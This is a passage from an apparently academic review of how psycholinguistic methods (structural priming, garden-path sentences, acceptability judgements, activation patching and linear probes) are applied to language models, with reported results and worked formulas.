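These results are all about the probability a model assigns to a sentence the researcher chose. When a model generates text freely, it can continue in many other ways, so a small shift in probability may not change what it produces.

*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* followed Pickering and Branigan's design and had chatbots complete a prime fragment and then a target fragment. ChatGPT completed the target with a prepositional structure 71% of the time after a prepositional prime and 58% of the time after a double-object prime. For Vicuna, the figures were 81% and 51%. As in people, priming was stronger when the two fragments had the same verb.

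Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, ran a larger test on seven models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions. The models completed fragments such as "The student sent the…" after different kinds of sentence. The table shows how often they produced each structure, averaged over the seven models.

| Sentence before the fragment | Prepositional completions | Double-object completions |
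|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One with neither structure | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| One with the other structure | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| One with the same structure | 27.3% | 9.0% |
| One with the same structure that also mentions the fragment's subject | 33.3% | 21.2% |

Prepositional completions rose from 9.1% to 27.3% after a prepositional prime, but more than half of that increase also occurred after a double-object prime. A prime that describes one transfer apparently makes a model more likely to describe another, in either structure. Comparing the third and fourth rows isolates the effect of structure. Matching primes added 7.4 percentage points for prepositional completions and 4.7 for double objects, which more than doubled the rate of double objects, the rarer structure. Pucci and colleagues interpret this larger relative increase as a sign of the inverse frequency effect.

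Completions that repeated the prime's structure also repeated more of its words. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a prepositional completion needs a word like "to", which the prime may also contain. Word repetition may also explain part of the jump in the last row, where the researchers linked the two sentences by reusing a noun, as in "gave a toy to a man. The man sent the…".

These rates depend on an automatic classifier. On completions that the researchers had labelled by hand, it was 86 to 90% accurate overall, but only 50 to 72% of the completions it labelled prepositional were correct. The hand-labelled sample had 100 completions per condition for each of three models. In that sample, unrelated primes mostly had effects in the expected direction, but only one effect was statistically significant, the one on Phi-2's prepositional completions compared with no prime. The large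 experiment is good evidence that priming affects what models write, but its exact percentages are less reliable.

### Priming as a test of shared mechanisms

Psycholinguists also use priming to test whether people process two kinds of sentence the same way, and whether a rejected garden-path analysis stays active. *Analysis of the Neglect-Zero Effect in Large Language Models* (Tanaka, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to inferences.

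People tend to infer from "Fewer than three circles are red" that some circles are red, although the sentence is literally true if none are. They also tend to infer from "Each circle is red or blue" that at least one circle is red and at least one is blue. On one theory, both inferences arise because people ignore cases in which a sentence is true only because some set is empty. The inference from "Some circles are red" to "not all are" supposedly comes instead from reasoning about why the speaker did not say "all".

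In the human version of the experiment, the prime forces participants to accept an empty case. For example, they must match "Each circle is red or blue" to a picture with no red circles, because the only alternative is clearly wrong. If the theory is right, they should then be more willing to accept "Fewer than three circles are red" for such a picture. A prime with "some" should not have this effect.

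Tanaka and colleagues described the pictures in words and tested six models, but three small ones failed the control questions. GPT-5 nano accepted the empty case in about 99% of targets and Gemma-3-27B in 96 to 97%, compared with 39 to 65% for people. These two models rarely made the inference, so a prime had almost nothing to suppress. GPT-5 nano showed no priming. Gemma and Llama 4 became less likely to accept an empty case after a prime that had forced them to accept one, though in a figure caption the researchers judged their analysis of Gemma inappropriate.

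The researchers conclude that the models do not ignore empty cases as people do. For the two models that accepted the empty case in nearly 100% of targets, this follows from their answers alone. Llama 4 is more informative because it accepted the empty case in only 30 to 74% of targets. But its reversed priming also appeared with "some", so the effect cannot show which inferences share a mechanism. Priming can reveal a shared mechanism only if the model makes the inferences and its responses move in a predictable direction.

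### Adding a prime's effect to a new sentence

Behaviour alone cannot show how a prime influences the next sentence. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, investigated this with steering vectors, lists of numbers added to a model's hidden states to change its output. They worked mainly with the 40-layer Llama-2-13B and got similar results with two smaller Llama models.

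To make a steering vector, they gave the model sentences that all had the same verb and structure, such as prepositional sentences with "gave". They recorded the hidden state at the verb of the last sentence, where the model has yet to choose a structure, and averaged it over ten such sequences. They then added this vector to the hidden state at the verb of a new sentence that had no prime, and measured the model's preference:

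Preference = P(prepositional version) / [P(prepositional version) + P(double-object version)]

If the prepositional version of a sentence is three times as probable as the other, the preference is 0.75.

Vectors from layer 10 did not reliably cause priming. From layer 15 on, vectors from prepositional primes raised the preference for the prepositional structure with all 22 verbs, and vectors from double-object primes lowered it. The new sentence always had a different verb from the prime, and the prime was not in the model's context, so the model could not have copied words from it directly. A single hidden state can therefore carry enough information to cause structural priming.

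The researchers also wanted to know whether the vectors encode how strongly each verb prefers one structure. Most interventions switch a property with two values, such as singular and plural, but a verb's preference can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Zhou's team compressed each vector to 50 numbers, z, and fitted a regression that predicts the verb's preference from them. To change the encoded preference, they moved z in the direction of the regression weights β, just far enough to reach the new value:

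Change in z = (desired prediction − current prediction) / |β|² × β

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with z = (1, 0) and β = (1, 2). The prediction is 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1. To raise it to 6, the formula adds (6 − 1)/5 × (1, 2) = (1, 2) to z. The new z is (2, 2), and the prediction is 2 + 4 = 6. The edited vector then replaces the original. For preferences, the regression uses a transformed scale that keeps the result between 0 and 1.

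With unedited vectors, a prime verb that favoured the prepositional structure increased the model's preference for that structure in the new sentence. When the researchers reversed the encoded preferences, changing 0.8 to 0.2 for example, the relationship reversed too. When they gave every verb the same extreme preference, the differences between verbs almost disappeared. This is strong evidence that the vectors encode how strongly each verb favours a structure, and that this information affects the model's later choices.

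The edits are weaker evidence about priming. They already worked at layer 5, where the vectors did not yet cause reliable priming. A vector recorded at "gave" also contains information about "gave" itself, so adding it to another verb's state may partly give that verb the preferences of "gave", even without a prime.

### Is learning from context driven by errors?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to adapt to examples in its context without any change to its parameters. Structural priming can be seen as a simple case, in which the prime is the example and the task is to repeat its structure. In 2025, the same three researchers reported that models show the inverse frequency effect when primes are in their context. They argued that in-context learning therefore involves something like error-driven learning.

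The steering vectors did not reproduce that effect. Error-driven learning predicts that a prepositional prime will be strongest when its verb rarely appears in that structure. With the unedited vectors, the strongest push towards the prepositional structure instead came from verbs that already favoured it.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for an error signal in the vectors, which they defined as

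Error = the verb's preference for the prepositional structure − s

where s is 1 for a prepositional prime and 0 for a double-object prime. For a verb with a preference of 0.2, the error is −0.8 after a prepositional prime and 0.2 after a double-object one. A probe could predict the error for verbs left out of its training, with a correlation of up to 0.91 in the middle layers. But the error is always negative after a prepositional prime and positive after a double-object one, so a probe could do well largely by detecting the prime's structure. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the signal partly reflects this.

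They conclude that the vectors contain an error signal that the model's later output does not use. This fits the unedited vectors, which show no inverse frequency effect. But when the researchers edited the signal, the model's preferences shifted from layer 15 on, by amounts that depended on the verb as error-driven learning predicts. Later layers can therefore respond to changes along this direction. They may not be responding to error, however, because the direction also carries information about the prime's structure.

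The 2025 argument could still be right despite the missing effect, because a single vector from one position may leave out part of what the model does with a real prime. Zhou and colleagues recorded the vector at the verb, before the words that reveal the structure, and suggest looking at later positions. They also suggest an explanation that no experiment has yet confirmed. The vector may capture something like residual activation, while the error-driven part of priming may change how the model processes later words, in which case one added vector could not reproduce it.

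The inverse frequency effect is also weaker evidence of error-driven learning in a model than in a person. Jumelet and colleagues point out that people produce the effect in their writing, so a model may simply have learned it from its training text. A model that infers a writer's habits would also show the effect, because a writer who uses the prepositional structure with a verb that rarely takes it gives stronger evidence of preferring that structure than one who uses it with a verb that often takes it. Training a model on text without the effect, and then testing whether the effect still appears, would show whether the model had merely learned it from human writing.

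## After the misreading: whether the rejected analysis persists

When readers of "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" reach "ran", they have to give up the analysis in which "the deer" is the object of "hunted". In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) asked students questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" and counted "yes" as an error, because the sentence does not say what he hunted. In their first experiment, 44.0% of the answers were "yes", and students were about as confident in these answers as in their correct ones. Yet in a later experiment, students correctly answered about 88% of questions like "Did the deer run into the woods?" They had adopted the new analysis without fully dropping the old one, whereas psycholinguists had long assumed that readers either repair such a sentence completely or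 fail to understand it.

Some of these errors may come from ordinary inference. If a man is hunting and a deer runs into the woods, he was probably hunting the deer. Christianson and colleagues estimated how often readers make such inferences by asking the same questions after sentences that do not mislead the reader.

| Sentence without a garden path | "Yes" after it | "Yes" after the matching garden path |
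|---|---|---|
| While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods | 21.4% | 44.0% |
| The letter … fell off the table while Susan wrote | 49.0% | 75.0% |
| The baby … spit up on the bed while Anna dressed | 12.5% | 65.6% |

The last row is the best evidence that the misreading persists, because "Anna dressed" without an object means she dressed herself, so readers have little reason to infer that she dressed the baby. With verbs like "wrote", by contrast, nearly half the answers were "yes" even without a garden path.

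In *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences*, Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues (2006) used structural priming to test whether the rejected analysis persists. Participants read a garden-path sentence and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed" aloud. In the first experiment, 33.6% of completions gave the verb an object, compared with 29.1% after the same sentence with a comma. The completions describe a different event, so readers' guesses about what the man hunted are less likely to explain them. Van Gompel and colleagues suggest that the first analysis leaves a memory trace or that readers do not finish reanalysing the sentence. Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) attribute lingering misreadings to competition between representations of the two analyses.

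### The same questions put to models

Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, gave GPT-2, Llama 2, Flan-T5 and RoBERTa 24 garden-path sentences, each split into five pieces. After each piece, they compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to "Did the man hunt the deer?" All four models still favoured "yes", the misreading, after "ran". With a comma after "hunted", only Llama 2 switched to "no" on average, though GPT-2 and Flan-T5 also rejected the misreading in more sentences than they did without the comma.

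All the models also answered "yes" to "Did the deer run into the woods?", where "yes" is correct. A model that favours "yes" would appear to combine both analyses, as people do. The comma comparison is essential because that bias would not make the model's answers depend on a comma.

Li and colleagues also used a probe to recover a parse tree from the hidden states. By the end of the sentence, the tree had shifted to the correct analysis in 45.8% of sentences for RoBERTa-large and 16.7% for GPT-2. They compare these figures with one of Christianson's experiments, in which people answered 35.4% of questions correctly, but recovering a tree and answering a question are different tasks. Even with the comma, the probe found the correct shift in only 62.5% of sentences for RoBERTa-large and 50.0% for GPT-2, so some of the failures may come from the probe rather than the models.

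Amouyal and colleagues asked people and a much larger set of models the same questions. People answered 95.4% of the simple questions correctly but only 37.0% of those about the misreading. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%. Like people, most models did better when the clauses came in the unambiguous order and when the noun was an implausible object, as in "While the man hunted the child ran into the woods". For people, plausibility mattered more than clause order. With verbs like "hunted" and a plausible object, the effect of clause order was not quite significant (p = 0.065), so many of the wrong answers probably came from inference.

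In another test, the models had to split each sentence in two, which removes any bias towards "yes". The correct answer is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all the models were over 90% accurate with the unambiguous clause order, and all were less accurate on garden-path sentences.

More recent models can overcome much of the problem by reasoning before they answer. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested 31 models on seven difficult structures. On sentences like the one about the deer, GPT-5 scored 32% with little reasoning and about 87% with more, while people scored 13.3%. Extra reasoning hardly helped o4-mini and made several small models worse. On sentences with two nested relative clauses, which strain human memory, GPT-5 scored 98% even with little reasoning.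 The researchers conjecture that models have ample working memory but, like people, find it hard to discard a wrong interpretation.

That is possible, but 32% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so GPT-5 was mostly answering "yes". A reader making a sensible inference about the hunt would also answer "yes". More reasoning may have led GPT-5 to apply a stricter standard instead of correcting its analysis.

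Longer reasoning does not show that a model is reanalysing the sentence either. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote somewhat more before answering questions about garden-path sentences, and more still when people found the item hard. But the correlation between length and human accuracy was at least as strong for sentences without a garden path (−0.60, against −0.54 for garden paths), so length seems to reflect the difficulty of the question in general.

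### A garden path as a prime

Ding tested whether the rejected analysis affects what models predict next, using 24 open models from 124 million to 70 billion parameters, 22 of which took part in the main experiments. Each model processed a prime and then an unrelated target, such as "While the nurse washed the baby". The primes came in several versions:

| Prime | Example |
|---|---|
| Garden path | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. |
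| Garden path with comma | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. |
| Verb without an object | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. |
| Verb without an object, with comma | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. |
| True object | While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods. |

In the target, the position of the comma shows whether "the baby" is an object. The model's preference for an object is therefore

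L = log P(While the nurse washed the baby,) − log P(While the nurse washed, the baby)

Comparing L after the first two primes would mix the effect of the rejected analysis with the effect of the comma, and comparing the first with the third would mix it with the choice of verb. Ding combines four primes to remove both:

Residue = (L after "hunted" − L after "slept") − (L after "hunted," − L after "slept,")

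The two primes in each bracket have the same punctuation, and both brackets compare the same two verbs. Suppose the four values of L, in order, are −1.0, −1.5, −2.0 and −1.8 nats. The first bracket is 0.5 and the second is −0.2, so the residue is 0.7 nats. It measures the part of the effect that appears only when the comma is missing and the verb allows an object, the conditions that create the garden path.

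The residue averaged 0.72 nats, enough to double the odds of an object in the target. This was 76% of the effect of a true object. The residue was positive in all 22 models and distinguishable from zero in all but the small Pythia-160M. It also appeared in 48 sets of sentences that Ding had held out (median 0.36 nats) and in Christianson's sentences (median 1.05 nats).

A model might instead learn from the prime that this writer leaves out commas after verbs like "hunted". Ding tested this with "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", which also lacks a comma but cannot have "they" as an object. The garden-path prime still had a larger effect than this control, by 0.47 nats on average, so most of the lingering effect depends on a noun that could be an object.

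The words "hunted the deer" might also prime "washed the baby" regardless of the rest of the sentence. "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods" contains the same words, but "the deer" cannot be the object of "hunted". This sentence's median priming effect was only 12% of the residue, but it was 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and over 50% in two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, so the local word sequence explains more of the effect in some of the stronger models.

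### A second effect in the opposite direction

A garden-path sentence also shows how its ambiguity is resolved, and a model could learn from that. Ding tested whether a model does by measuring the surprisal of "cried" after "While the nurse washed the baby". Surprisal would be higher if the rejected analysis still influenced the model, because the model would treat "the baby" as an object, and lower if the model had adapted to the correct structure.

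The two effects nearly cancelled out. On this measure the residue averaged only 0.05 nats, and it was significantly positive in five models and significantly negative in four. Across sentences, however, 21 of 22 models showed the same pattern: the more that omitting the comma from the prime raised the surprisal of its disambiguating word, the lower the surprisal of "cried". In all 22, the surprisal of "cried" was higher when the model more strongly predicted an object after the prime's verb. Of the two accounts of structural priming, residual activation fits the persistence of the object analysis, and error-driven learning fits the adaptation.

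Sentences with stronger garden paths may differ in other ways, so Ding also kept the beginning of each prime fixed and changed only its ending. More surprising disambiguating words strengthened the adaptation in the three models where the earlier analysis had found it, but not in two where it had not. The causal evidence for adaptation is therefore good but covers few models. Ding did not run this experiment on people, but it would distinguish between the two accounts in them, since readers should build the same object analysis from the same beginning.

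### Where the rejected analysis remains

A left-to-right transformer never revises its earlier states, so its states at "the deer" reflect only the words before "ran". The garden path and the true-object prime share those words, so the states are identical in both. Later words can still use these states through attention.

This guarantees that the old states remain available, but not that later predictions depend on them. The model could instead rely on its states at "ran into the woods", which are more recent and can encode the corrected analysis. To find out which states are used, Ding applied activation patching to nine models, taking the replacement states from the version with a comma, where "the deer" is already a subject. In one test, the target had access to replaced states at "the deer", and in the other, to replaced states at the later clause.

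| Model | Residue (nats) | Left after replacing "the deer" | Left after replacing the later clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.46 | 65% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.09 | 28% | 103% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.95 | 71% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.61 | 1% | 194% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.52 | 1% | 189% |
| All nine models, pooled | – | 37% | 101% |

In every model, the residue depended more on the states at "the deer" than on those of the later clause. Replacing the later clause nearly doubled the residue in the two largest models, a difference between models that the pooled 101% does not show. The residue probably grew because the replacement also removed the adaptation, which had been offsetting part of it.

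Patching leaves the target with states from two sentences, and the mismatch alone might disturb the model. Ding checked this by inserting states for "the deer" from another context where it was an object. In the seven models tested, between 70% and 111% of the residue remained, so replacing the states does little harm if the analysis stays the same.

There is strong evidence that later predictions use the states at "the deer", but mixed evidence that they use the code for the noun's role that a probe finds there. A probe trained on sentences without commas was 96 to 99% accurate at classifying a noun as an object or a subject in sentences with commas. But shifting the states along the probe's direction reduced the residue more than random shifts did in only three of seven models.

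### When the human measures do not transfer

Van Gompel's original comparison is misleading when applied to models. Ding had 12 models complete fragments such as "While the nurse washed" after either a garden-path prime or the same prime with a comma, as in the human study. In seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models, completions with an object were significantly less common after the garden-path prime. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 17.6 percentage points.

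The models had copied the prime's punctuation. After a garden-path prime, up to 29% of a model's completions were garden paths, such as "While the nurse washed the baby cried", compared with at most 2.4% after a comma prime. Garden-path completions count as having no object. Van Gompel's participants spoke their completions, so they could not copy punctuation.

Excluding the garden-path completions made the difference positive in all 12 models, with a median of 10 percentage points, but the exclusion can create an effect by itself. If 40 of 100 completions have an object and 20 are garden paths, excluding the garden paths raises the share with an object from 40% to 50%. The contrast with four primes is better evidence because it compares primes with the same punctuation. In that contrast, completions with an object were 5.0 percentage points more common on average, and the difference was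 positive in 11 of the 12 models.

Asking questions does not measure the same thing as priming either. The models answered "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" much more often after the garden path than after the same sentence with a comma. But the sentences that increased "yes" answers most did not tend to leave the largest residue. The correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.30 to 0.15 in the ten models that answered the control questions correctly. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because both measures gave consistent results when Ding split the data in half. Hanna and Mueller had also found that models had features for both readings of an ambiguous fragment but made little use of them when answering questions. A model's wrong answers are therefore poor evidence that the rejected analysis affects its later predictions.

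### Corrected statements

Ding also tested whether information persists after an explicit correction. The models received text such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", followed by "To confirm, the meeting is on". The control version replaced "meeting" with "dinner" in the first sentence, so "Thursday" appeared equally often in both.

In eight of nine models, the old value still raised the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" compared with the control, by a factor of about 1.8 to 10 (0.6 to 2.3 nats). In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lowered those odds. These results show that adding a correction to a model's context is not equivalent to removing the mistake. The measure is only a difference from the control, so the models would not necessarily answer "Thursday".

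The old value often reached the answer by a different route than the rejected analysis did. In six models, the effect remained when only the answer was blocked from attending to the original statement, but disappeared when all later words were blocked from attending to it. The old value must therefore have reached the answer through words after the statement, including the correction itself. In the other three models, including Llama-3.1-70B, the answer depended more directly on the original statement.

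### Failed predictions

Ding recorded predictions before each confirmatory experiment, and several failed. One was that the comparison with humans would work without controlling for punctuation. Another was that, in the held-out sentences, a stronger expectation of an object would make the later "cried" more surprising. This was true in only 6 of 15 models, which weakens the claim that the two effects depend on different properties of the prime.

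In a further experiment, Ding tried to strengthen the first analysis with contexts such as "The man had been tracking the deer since dawn". Ding required these contexts to raise the expectation of an object in more than 70% of the sentence sets. They did so in only 48 to 64%, depending on the model, so the experiment could not test the prediction.

The effects also varied with the type of garden path. After NP/S sentences such as "The student forgot the solution was in the back of the book", the residue was positive in 19 of 22 models but averaged only 0.03 nats, and the models showed no sign of adaptation. Even a true object had little effect in that test, because the prime and target had different structures. For MV/RR sentences, six of nine models showed adaptation, but the effect did not grow with the strength of the first analysis in any model.

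Ding devised the four-prime contrast after inspecting results from two models, so the strongest support for it comes from the held-out sentences and the later experiments. All the sentences were in English, and the patching covered only nine of the 24 models.

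## Judging grammaticality: probabilities, answers and hidden states

Linguists find out what a language allows mainly by asking its speakers. In an acceptability judgement, a speaker reads a sentence and rates how natural it sounds, often on a scale from 1 to 7. The rating is only indirect evidence about grammar. "The horse raced past the barn fell" follows the rules of English but sounds wrong to most people, while "The key to the cabinets are rusty" contains a grammatical error that readers sometimes miss. Linguists therefore distinguish acceptability, which they measure, from grammaticality, which they infer from it.

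Grammaticality also differs from probability. Chomsky made this point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Neither was likely to occur in English text, yet English speakers judge only the first to be grammatical. Chomsky concluded that if we ranked word sequences by probability, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be mixed throughout the list.

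A language model outputs probabilities, which makes it hard to tell what it has learned about grammar. Researchers have compared the probabilities of closely matched sentences, asked the model whether sentences are grammatical, and looked for information about grammaticality in its hidden states.

### What a comparison of probabilities measures

The best-known test of matched sentences in English is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". A model passes a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The difference in probability can be small. Futrell (2026) reports that GPT-2 assigns "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times the probability of "The key to the cabinets are rusty", a difference of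 1.7 bits.

Comparing unmatched sentences is much harder because extra words, rare words and unusual events all lower a sentence's probability. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) contrast "The key to the cabinets are on the table" with a longer, grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to go into its keyhole. People probably write the short ungrammatical sentence more often than the long grammatical one, so a good model should give the ungrammatical one a higher probability.

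Researchers can correct for length and word frequency with the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR = (1/N) Σ [log P(word | preceding words) − log P(word)]

N is the number of words, and P(word) is the word's overall frequency. Suppose a four-word sentence has a total surprisal of 32 bits, and its words would total 48 bits if frequency alone determined their probabilities. Its SLOR is (48 − 32)/4 = 4. An eight-word sentence with totals of 60 and 100 bits has an SLOR of (100 − 60)/8 = 5. The longer sentence is far less probable but has the higher SLOR, because SLOR corrects for length and word frequency, though not for plausibility.

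Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, argues that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models. When asked which of two continuations is better, a model may choose one that is likely but ungrammatical. Katzir illustrates this with GPT-4 conversations from April 2023, but says that the argument does not depend on them. People also make grammatical errors but can correct them with more time, whereas Katzir holds that extra time does not help a model. That claim is out of date for models that reason before answering, since extra reasoning changed many of GPT-5's answers about garden-path sentences.

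Leivada and colleagues raised another objection in 2024. They argued that if probability revealed grammaticality, some probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and that no threshold does.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, reply that we should not expect such a threshold. In their account, a writer first chooses a message and then expresses it, usually grammatically but occasionally with an error. For a well-matched pair, this gives approximately

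log P(grammatical sentence) = log P(message)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) = log P(message) + log ε + c

where ε is the small probability of an error and c is roughly constant. Subtracting one line from the other removes the message, however unlikely it is. Without a matched pair, differences between messages can easily outweigh the cost of an error.

Their example uses moons. Suppose the message that the moon emerges has a surprisal of 20 bits, the message that several moons emerge has a surprisal of 27, and a grammatical error adds 5. "The moon emerges" then has a surprisal of 20 bits, "The moon emerge" 25 and "The moons emerge" 27, so the ungrammatical sentence is more probable than the grammatical "The moons emerge". GPT-2 shows this pattern. "The moon emerge" and "The moons emerge" differ by only one letter, so nearly identical sentences can still express different messages.

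Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested the account on about 280,000 English and Chinese pairs. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, as expected if both depend on the same message. Pairs with larger differences in probability also had larger differences in human ratings. When the researchers pooled the English sentences without regard to pairs, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even with corrections for length and frequency, compared with 50% for guessing. The same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of matched pairs.

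This answers the objection about thresholds, because even a model that had learned the grammar well would show poor separation. It does not fully answer Katzir, because the subtraction leaves log ε + c, which measures how rare the error is. A model could learn that "The cats licked itself" is rarer than "The cats licked themselves" without representing what that error has in common with a misplaced verb.

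### Asking the model

Answering a direct question about whether a sentence is grammatical takes more than knowledge of grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues point out that a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical" could know as much about sentence structure as another model and still be unable to answer.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested models' grammatical judgments both by asking them questions and by comparing the probabilities they assigned to sentences. They tested three models from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 series on 735 sentence pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Some prompts asked whether one sentence was a good sentence of English, and others asked which of the two was better. Comparing probabilities nearly always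 gave the highest accuracy. Models that did better than chance were more accurate when the question showed them both sentences than when it showed only one.

Questions about single sentences make prompting look worse than it is, because the probability measure always compares two sentences. Questions that show both sentences are a fairer test, and probabilities were generally more accurate there too. Hu and Levy gave the models no worked examples and tested no chat models, whose probabilities OpenAI did not release. They conclude that a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks a grammatical rule. They suggest treating a model's probabilities as its competence (what it knows) and its answers as its performance (what it does with that knowledge).

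Two papers in *PNAS* reached opposite conclusions about the same sentences because they used different methods. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023), Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three models whether sentences were grammatical. Accuracy was close to chance on some tasks, the answers were unstable, and the models tended to say "yes". In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues took the same sentences, wrote matched counterparts and compared probabilities.

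Both results can be correct if a model is biased towards "yes". Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for a grammatical sentence and 0.7 for its ungrammatical counterpart. It answers "yes" to both and scores 50%, even though the probability of "yes" is higher for the grammatical sentence.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied that this holds models to an easier standard, because people can judge a sentence without seeing a counterpart. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues answered that a fair test has to suit the system being evaluated. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Dentella and colleagues showed that the three models could not reliably report whether a sentence was grammatical, which matters to anyone who relies on the models' answers. The reply to that study showed that the models' predictions nevertheless favoured grammatical sentences.

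Newer models can do well when the errors are crude. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic, judge 5,000 ordinary sentences and 5,000 damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. It accepted 93.72% of the ordinary sentences and 6.28% of the damaged ones. These figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model had seen the sentences in pairs and picked the better one each time, so it may not have judged each sentence on its own.

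Wang and colleagues also gave six open models a few worked examples and then asked for yes-or-no judgements. For every model and test, a probe trained on the model's hidden states was more accurate than the model's own answers. The smaller models' answers were close to chance on BLiMP. None of the six had been trained to follow instructions, so the gap may be smaller in chat models.

### The difference between two averages

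Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used one of the simplest probes available, the mass-mean probe, which has little room to learn grammar from its labelled examples. It averages the hidden states of grammatical sentences, averages those of ungrammatical sentences, and uses the difference between the two averages as its direction:

θ = average(grammatical) − average(ungrammatical)

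A new state x, measured from the overall average, counts as grammatical if θ·x is positive.

Suppose each state has two numbers, and the averages are (5, 6) for grammatical sentences and (3, 2) for an equal number of ungrammatical ones. Then θ = (2, 4), and the overall average is (4, 4). A new sentence with the state (7, 3) differs from that average by (3, −1). The dot product of this difference with θ is 2 × 3 + 4 × (−1) = 2, which is positive, so the probe classifies the sentence as grammatical. A state of (5, 2) differs from the average by (1, −2), which gives 2 − 8 = −6, so the probe classifies that sentence as ungrammatical.

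Li and Kim tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, using the last layer's hidden state at each sentence's final punctuation mark. They computed θ from 1,600 sentences at a time, drawn from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, and applied it to BLiMP. They counted a BLiMP set as a success if accuracy was at least 5% higher than with scrambled labels and the difference was significant. The share of successful sets rose with model size, from 13.4% in the smallest Pythia model to 94.0% in Qwen3-14B.

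In a second experiment, they trained each probe on one BLiMP set and tested it on others. As expected, there was no signal at the word before an error, but there was one at the error itself, for example at "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". Probes also worked across different kinds of error. Accuracy was higher within a grammatical phenomenon than between phenomena, but leaving out tests on the same phenomenon as the training set lowered the success rate at the end of the sentence by only about 2% on average.

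Grammatical sentences also tend to be more probable and more sensible than ungrammatical ones, so Li and Kim checked whether the probes relied on those differences.

| Possible confusion | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Train on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones | Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points |
| Plausibility | Train on plausible sentences and test on implausible ones | Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on average |
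| Plausibility, truth, vividness and similar properties | Use grammar probes to detect these properties | 11.2% of probes succeeded, against 55.9% between grammatical sets |
| The same properties | Remove their direction from θ | Almost no change |

The probability test is the most convincing, because a probe that tracked probability would have learned to prefer the wrong sentences. The last test subtracts the part of θ that lies along the plausibility direction. If θ is (2, 4) and plausibility lies along (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4). When Li and Kim instead removed the average direction found for other sets of grammatical errors, the probes stopped working. This confirms that the subtraction can remove a signal and that different kinds of error share a direction.

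The signal also carried over between languages in some models. Li and Kim trained probes on English and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin in five of the strongest models. In the Llama models, these probes succeeded nearly as often as probes trained on the tested language, but their success rate dropped sharply in Qwen3-4B and an OLMo model.

Li and Kim regard the question of whether language models can represent grammaticality as settled. The controls support a general signal distinct from probability, but a single direction in the hidden states recovers it only weakly. Across the five models, successful probes averaged 66.6% accuracy in English and 61.4% in the other languages when trained on the same language, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was low partly because Li and Kim chose the simplest probe and did not search for the best layer.

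### Learning from damaged text

Wang and colleagues did search for the best layer, and they used a more flexible linear probe. They damaged 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, then trained the probe to tell the originals from the damaged versions. They tested it on BLiMP, on the tests now called SyntaxGym, by Hu and Gauthier's team, and on CoLA, a collection of single sentences labelled for acceptability. The table compares the probe with average log-probability per token in two of the six models. For single sentences, the score is the chance that a grammatical sentence scores higher than an ungrammatical one. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

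| Test | Gemma-2-9B, probability | Gemma-2-9B, probe | OLMo-3-7B, probability | OLMo-3-7B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, matched pairs | 75% | 88% | 79–80% | 80–81% |
| BLiMP, single sentences | 58% | 79% | 61–62% | 71–72% |
| CoLA, single sentences | 62–65% | 79–81% | 68–70% | 74–76% |
| SyntaxGym, single sentences | 49–54% | 67–71% | 52–56% | 55–60% |

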